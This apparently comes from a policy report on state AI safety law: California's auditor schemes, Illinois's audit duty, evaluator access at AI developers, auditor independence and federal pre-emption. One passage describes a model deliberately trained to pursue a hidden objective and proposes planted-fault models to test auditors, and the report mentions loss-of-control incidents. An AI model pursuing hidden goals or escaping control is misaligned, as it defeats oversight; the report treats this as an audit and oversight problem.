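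AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registering looks easy, since an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any credentials, a short description of its services and its standard procedure. The register will therefore mainly list who is in business, while designation under SB 813 should be closer to a mark of competence.

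| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | Designation for expert risk assessors | A register of auditors who check compliance with state law | A yearly audit duty |
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Start date in the statute | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
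| Main independence rule | Fees at market rates that never depend on the result | No interest or relationship likely to impair judgement | Conflict screening; no financial interest between auditor and developer |
| Who sees the results | Not specified | The developer | The public |

Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework. A developer might still want an audit because, under the law, one that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The developer could present a good audit to a jury as evidence of care, and the injured person could use a bad one against the developer.

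An early draft of the bill went much further, according to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The attorney general would have designated the organisations, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators were right to drop that presumption, because a lenient auditor could have given a developer a strong defence before anyone had checked the auditor's work.

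AB 1405 has the more detailed independence rules. Auditors may not review their own work, discuss employment with the developer during the audit, or audit anything they were materially responsible for as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months. But they may join the developer the day after the audit ends, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and their licensing board handles complaints about them.

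The auditor's report must cover the results, suggested fixes and whether the developer followed its internal safety standards. It must also list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access. That list would be useful to an investigator, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, however, so an attorney general could send a civil investigative demand to the auditor as well as to the developer.

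### The governor's faster timetable

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom told the agency to carry them out sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for SB 813's criteria eight months earlier, to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the register 13 months earlier, to 1 December 2027. The order cannot change a statute, so companies could still lawfully hire unregistered auditors until the ban on them starts in January 2029.

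Illinois's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. Under the new dates, California's register should open a month before that instead of a year after it, and the criteria for expert assessors should have been public for eight months. Illinois developers and officials could use both when choosing or judging an auditor.

Newsom also asked the agency whether California should require large developers to have designated auditors inside their laboratories. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency answered that the state should set baseline safety standards and then require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the recommendations but noted that they left the legislature to decide who selects the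 auditors and who pays them (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026). Those two decisions will affect the auditors' independence more than any others.

The voluntary scheme may soon become mandatory. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to put independent verification into law. On 7 December, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* on the Assure Act, a bill that would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies. In September, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the two new laws were a first step towards more required audits.

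### The audit duty in Illinois

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as an annual audit of a large developer's compliance, with detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflict screening and publication of the report. Smaller frontier developers are exempt. A developer can follow a federal standard instead of the state's only if the federal standard requires audits that are at least as rigorous.

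A compliance audit is only as demanding as the promises in the developer's own safety framework. Suppose one company promises to test every model for hacking ability before its employees use it, and another promises only to "consider" such tests. If both keep their word, both could get a clean report, even though the second company's models might be far more dangerous.

Comparing promises with records is also the part of an inquiry that state lawyers and technologists least need help with. The Illinois audit would still help, because it happens every year, even if no one suspects a breach, and the auditor works with the developer's own records. But the state might still not learn what an unreleased model can do. California's recommended approach would deal with weak promises directly, because the state would set minimum standards and auditors would check against them.

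Illinois developers need auditors soon. MultiState calculated that the law left about a year and a half after its passage in 2026 to build the necessary expertise. By December 2026, only 13 months remained.

### What evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have already given outside evaluators access by private agreement. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026)), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

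In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable while the company repairs a flaw that others could exploit, but a state should hear of a serious danger immediately.

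Two of METR's assessments from 2026 show how much the subject can affect what companies remove. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks of AI agents inside their companies. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic removed far more from METR's October assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help its competitors.

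States may need evidence about progress towards self-improving AI more than evidence on any other subject. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, wants California's verification organisations to make assessing it their first priority. Under terms like Anthropic's, the public would probably see little of this evidence. Auditors, like a coalition's evaluators, should therefore have to send the state an unredacted report.

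States should also copy a term that METR obtained from Anthropic. It lets METR disclose that the company removed material and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on that material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

However well it is drafted, an access agreement leaves the auditor dependent on the developer's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Under a legal duty like the one in Illinois, a developer that dismisses one auditor must at least find another.

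### Three ways for states to share private audits

States could start with a common register of auditors. The Government Operations Agency estimated that running California's would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate is for an earlier version of the bill, and the register will cover far more than frontier AI. Even so, three states with separate registers might spend $15 million to $30 million a year, while the shared technical office described earlier would cost $8 million.

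The cost also falls on auditors, since California can charge them fees up to the reasonable cost of the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and fees covered the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large consulting firm could pay that in all three states, but a small non-profit with excellent evaluators might not be able to pay it in one. New York and Illinois could avoid adding to the burden by accepting California's register and publishing any extra conditions of their own.

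States could also accept a single audit under several states' laws. The auditor would establish the facts once, such as which tests the developer ran and when, and add a short schedule applying each state's law, as the Multistate Tax Commission's auditors do for company taxes. SB 813 already requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. If California makes audits compulsory, its legislature could include the same rule, so that an audit done for Illinois would also count in California.

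If states rely on a single audit and the auditor overlooks a dangerous flaw, they will all overlook it too. States can reduce this risk by changing the auditor every two or three years and by employing a few people to check the auditor's work.

That checking team could be quite small. If four technical staff each spent ten months a year checking the audits of eight large developers, they would have five person-months for each developer's audit. The specialists Stein and colleagues surveyed estimated that judging someone else's evidence on one model would take three to 20 person-months, so the team would have to choose what to examine. At the salaries in the sample budget for a shared office, the four would cost about $1.35 million a year with benefits, or $450,000 for each of three states.

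Checking a random sample of the auditor's conclusions would be a good use of the team's time. Suppose an audit contains 200 conclusions and the team repeats the work behind 20 of them. If 20 of the 200 were wrong, the team would have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one error. If ten were wrong, the chance would be 66 per cent. The auditor must not know in advance which conclusions the team will pick.

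### Whether developers should pay their auditors

An auditor who wants to be hired again has reason to go easy on the client. Financial auditing is the clearest test of this objection, because companies have long paid the auditors who check their accounts. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years in accounts that Andersen had approved.

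Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but only independent directors may hire them, and auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner leading a company's audit must hand it over to someone else after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and gets its money from fees on listed companies and brokers, not from the audit firms.

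The Board found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent of those it inspected in 2024. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the Board picks many audits that look risky, and a poorly supported audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But these firms have experience and detailed standards, which AI auditors lack. States should expect many weak AI audits at first, even from honest auditors.

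The people who inspect auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. They had help from former Board employees whom KPMG had hired and from one person who still worked at the Board. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A team of four checking AI auditors would face the same temptation, since its members' most likely future employers would be the auditors they inspect.

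A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence on how to pay auditors. Factories there hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors reported 7 per cent of factories over the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually were. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

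The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one helped. States could therefore adopt all the changes together. Developers would pay a set fee into a shared fund, the states would assign an auditor from the register, and the checking team would repeat part of the auditor's work. California's recommendations allow this, because the legislature has yet to decide who selects and pays auditors. The main difficulty would be assigning auditors at random when only a handful can do the job, so states may have to rotate them instead.

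Other ties need attention too. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they assess. Yet it uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to sell services based on Anthropic's models. Under AB 1405, Accenture might have to show that this relationship would not be expected to impair its judgement. Non-profits have less obvious ties. Gyges points out that METR has disclosed its staff's strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that METR investigated OpenAI's agents using free computing credits from OpenAI.

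None of this proves that METR softened its findings, and its report on OpenAI contained plenty that was unwelcome to the company. A ban on every social tie would exclude most of the people who understand these models. It would be more practical to require auditors to disclose such ties and to pay for their computing from the shared fund.

### The same few experts

Private auditing, like pooling, does not create more experts. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. If eight large developers each took in six evaluators, as Anthropic has, they would need 48 people, more than four times the technical staff planned for the shared office.

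The same people also move among developers, researchers and government. Ziosi worked on *Trust but Verify* with 17 other writers and advisers. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for the California agency that administers SB 53. Such moves spread knowledge, but they mean that auditors will often assess former colleagues.

Private auditors have an advantage in recruiting. They can pay more than a state, hire faster and spread the cost over many clients. If the law requires audits, they can also expect years of steady work, which gives them a reason to train newcomers. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, so there is at least some interest in building a profession. But training takes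 time, and in 2028 developers, auditors and states will still be competing for much the same people.

### Judging an audit without experts

A state without a technologist might accept a poor audit because it looks thorough. The Tech Policy Press article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that there is no real enforcement if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies being regulated. Private auditors only partly address this concern, because someone working for the state still has to notice when an auditor has asked the wrong question.

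A lawyer working alone can catch some problems with an audit. An audit is inadequate, whatever its conclusions, if the auditor never ran the model, saw only the transcripts the developer selected, or had only two days on site. The list of limitations that AB 1405 requires should reveal such gaps, so other states should require one too.

States could test an auditor's competence with a problem whose answer is already known. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had only the access an outside customer would have, did not. The checking team could prepare a few such models with planted faults and ask every applicant to examine them before joining the common register. A state with no experts could then compare the auditors' scores, although an auditor that found the planted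 faults might still miss a kind nobody had anticipated.

States could instead employ the auditors themselves. Khan argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That argument is strong if a government can hire the evaluators, but so far most states cannot. They could begin with private auditors and a team of four to check their work, then track how often the team overturns an auditor's conclusions. If this happens regularly and the auditors do not improve, the states would be paying for the same work twice and should use the developers' fees to hire their own evaluators.

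## Federal pre-emption and other limits on state power

States can pool only the powers they still have. If Congress pre-empted their AI laws, meaning it passed a statute that displaced them, a pooled arrangement built on those laws would lose its legal basis. Congress has not done so, but President Trump has tried to get a similar result through an executive order and lawsuits. Courts can also strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce or free speech too heavily.

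### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the US attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The department's memo creating the task force lists interference with interstate commerce among the grounds for suing.

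An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, because the Constitution gives supremacy to federal laws and treaties, and an order is neither. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal law, and companies must obey the state law until a judge blocks it. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, has made this argument since the week Trump signed the order. EPIC campaigns against pre-emption, but few constitutional lawyers would dispute this point.

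Federal agencies can displace state law only where Congress has given them the power. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts do not have to follow a policy statement. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the rules in question before the Commission asked for comments.

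The administration also has leverage through the broadband programme, which is worth $42.5 billion in total. A state that relies on that money might hesitate to copy California's frontier law. Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

### Results in court so far

The first big case was about Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined it in April 2026. The department argued that the law's exemption for systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination authorised unequal treatment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not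 to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it. On 14 May, before any ruling, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to consumers, which gave the administration much of what it wanted but no precedent to use against other states.

Minnesota kept its law, which bans AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed on 4 September. The judge did not make a final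 ruling on whether the law violates free speech, so Minnesota could still lose.

Neither case involved a frontier safety law. The arguments against Colorado would be hard to reuse against the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because those laws do not tell developers how their models should treat different groups of people.

### Interstate commerce and free speech

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not unduly burden that commerce even when Congress has not acted, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local companies over outsiders, but they usually uphold laws that treat both alike unless the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits.

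In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers, most of them in other states, challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs bred in very small pens. The Supreme Court let the ban stand and rejected the idea that a state law is void simply because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

Developers have a better argument than the farmers did. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest in other states, but nobody would train a separate frontier model for each state, so one state's rule about training in effect applies everywhere. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block a takeover offer to shareholders across the country. A state order forbidding the release of a model nationwide would be vulnerable on similar grounds. The three frontier laws require much less. They are mainly about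 disclosure, and a developer can use one framework for all three states. They would probably survive a challenge, though no court appears to have decided the question.

States gain no extra power over interstate commerce by acting jointly. In the 1980s, Massachusetts and Connecticut passed matching laws that admitted banks from elsewhere in New England but excluded banks from other regions. The Supreme Court upheld the laws in *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985) because Congress had authorised them. Without that authorisation, the Court said, the commerce clause would have barred a group of states from excluding outsiders this way. A pool that treated developers based in member states more leniently would face the same objection.

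A pool that treats all developers alike may be safer from legal challenge than its members would be separately. Much of the burden developers complain about comes from conflicting rules, and matching laws and a single examination reduce that burden. The larger the pool, the more it resembles a national regulator, but that objection falls under the separate rule on when Congress must consent to a compact.

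Free speech challenges may be the greater danger for disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because those parts forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects. A safety framework is more factual, but a developer could argue that a judgement about catastrophic risk is also an opinion. California, New York and Illinois are in different federal appeals circuits, so a ruling against one state's law would not bind courts in the other two. But the laws are nearly identical, so a developer that won in one circuit could reuse its arguments in the others.

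### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Congress has the clearest power to displace state law but has so far declined to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a narrower proposal, the Great American AI Act.

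For three years, states would not be allowed to pass, keep or enforce any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that this would affect the three frontier laws most. States would keep their general laws, including consumer protection statutes, and could still regulate how companies offer and use AI after release. The line between regulating development and regulating a released product is not always clear. A law that makes a chatbot disclose that it is not human concerns a released product, but one that requires a developer to train its chatbot not to encourage self-harm might count as regulating development.

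In exchange, the draft would impose federal duties much like the states' own. Large developers would also have to hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, would get $300 million over three years. That averages $100 million a year, more than 12 times the sample budget for a shared state office.

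The bar would also cover enforcement. If a state discovered a breach of its frontier law shortly before the draft took effect, it might have to wait three years to sue, and the limitation period could run out in the meantime. To preserve its claim, the state would need a tolling agreement, which the developer would have little reason to sign.

The draft met resistance at once. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats and 98 Republicans) asked Congress to remove the pre-emption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July.

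The new bill drops the general bar on regulating development. It would instead stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets and mentions no expiry date. All three states enacted their laws before the bill appeared, so they could argue that their obligations are not "new". Congress should settle this in the text, because otherwise courts will take years to decide it.

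The bill may be stronger on incident reporting than the laws it would replace. The summary lists loss of control of a model as a reportable incident without requiring that anyone be hurt. Under that wording, a developer would probably have had to report an episode like the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law did not cover.

The bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

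Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, could veto such a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that pre-emption would require a bipartisan compromise. The election makes that claim even more likely to be true.

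### One federal regulator or many state enforcers

Supporters of a single federal regulator can cite the shortage of experts. A national centre could bring them together, buy computing power once and draw on classified weapons information that state employees cannot normally see. Developers would answer one set of questions, and small states would get the same protection as California without paying for it.

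They also object to a few large states setting rules for the rest of the country. California, New York and Illinois have about 22 per cent of the country's population, yet their rules shape models used everywhere, and people in other states have no vote on those rules. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier traces the proper division of authority to the founders' decision to replace the Articles of Confederation, under which states had often obstructed one another's trade.

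State attorneys general reply that Washington has not acted. In 2025, 40 of them, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, called it "irresponsible" to stop all state action while Congress fails to legislate, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). State attorneys general also answer to the residents who complain to them, and a new president cannot redirect 50 state offices as he can a single federal agency.

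The argument for concentration is strongest for testing, because a model's hacking ability is the same in Tennessee as in New York, and one good team can measure it for everyone. The argument is much weaker for deciding whether to sue, because if a sole enforcer chooses to do nothing, nobody else can act. The expertise would also exist only if Congress paid for it, and the $300 million is an authorisation, so Congress would normally have to appropriate the money separately.

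### A federal rule that states may enforce

Congress could write one set of rules and let states enforce them. The federal law on children's online privacy works this way, and states used it against Meta. Under the FRONTIER Act, attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' incident and audit reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A developer that withheld a required report for 30 days could owe $30 million, far more than any of the three state laws allows for a single violation.

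This would suit pooling well. If 20 states opted in, they would all receive the same audit report, and a shared office could read it once for all of them. But the states would get a redacted copy, while federal officials could see the full version. A state that thought a redaction went too far could ask the Commerce Department to review it within 30 days.

The rules on overlapping lawsuits are a bigger weakness. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) requires a state to notify the US attorney general before suing, or when it sues if earlier notice is not feasible. If the attorney general then sues over the same violations, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. It can resume only if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue, settle cheaply and leave the states unable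 to resume their cases. Congress could prevent this by letting states object to the settlement in court, or by letting their cases resume if the federal one stalls for a year.

### Sharing federal test results

The federal centre could also test models and send the results to states, which would help offices that have no evaluators to run such tests themselves. It already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those companies might cooperate less if they expected their results to reach an attorney general who was investigating them, so the scheme would work better if testing were compulsory.

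Some of the centre's results would also be classified, and those shared with a state could fall under its public-records law even if federal law exempts them from disclosure. Federal agencies can usually refuse to let their staff testify in cases that do not involve the federal government, so a state could have a damning test result but no witness to defend it. An agreement between the centre and the states should say which results states will receive, how soon, who may read them and who will explain them in court. States would still need a few technologists of their own, because the centre might never test for sycophancy or other problems that matter mainly to consumers.

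### A federal floor

Under a floor, federal law would set minimum duties and states could add to them. Federal medical privacy rules work roughly this way, leaving stricter state laws in place. A floor would protect people in the 47 states without a frontier law and let the other three keep experimenting. Developers would object, with some justification, that it preserves the patchwork of state laws they want to end.

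Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than the June draft's 15 days. But the draft required audits every six months, while Illinois requires one a year and has different rules about publication. If a judge compared whole statutes, a state could lose a strict deadline because its audit rule was weak. Comparing the laws duty by duty would be fairer, and states with matching laws could jointly defend each duty.

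### Which forms of pooling would survive

The table assumes that Congress passes each proposal as its sponsors have described it.

| Form of pooling | No federal law | June draft's three-year bar | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general coalitions | Yes | Yes, under general laws | Yes, and could enforce the federal Act | Yes |
| Joint examinations | Yes, if states create the power | Only of released products | Little room beside federal audits | Yes, if stricter than federal rules |
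| Shared technical office | Yes | Yes, but without state developer fees | Yes, but probably without state developer fees | Yes |
| Matching frontier laws | Yes, unless courts strike them down | No, for three years | Probably not | Yes, if more protective |
| Interstate compact | Yes | Mainly for sharing evidence | Mainly for sharing evidence | Yes |

Coalitions are the safest form because they can rely on consumer protection statutes that every pre-emption proposal leaves in place. A shared office would keep much of its work but could lose the developer fees that supply half its sample budget. Its founders should therefore write its contracts to cover consumer protection cases and any federal law that states may enforce, and build up the reserve while the fees last.
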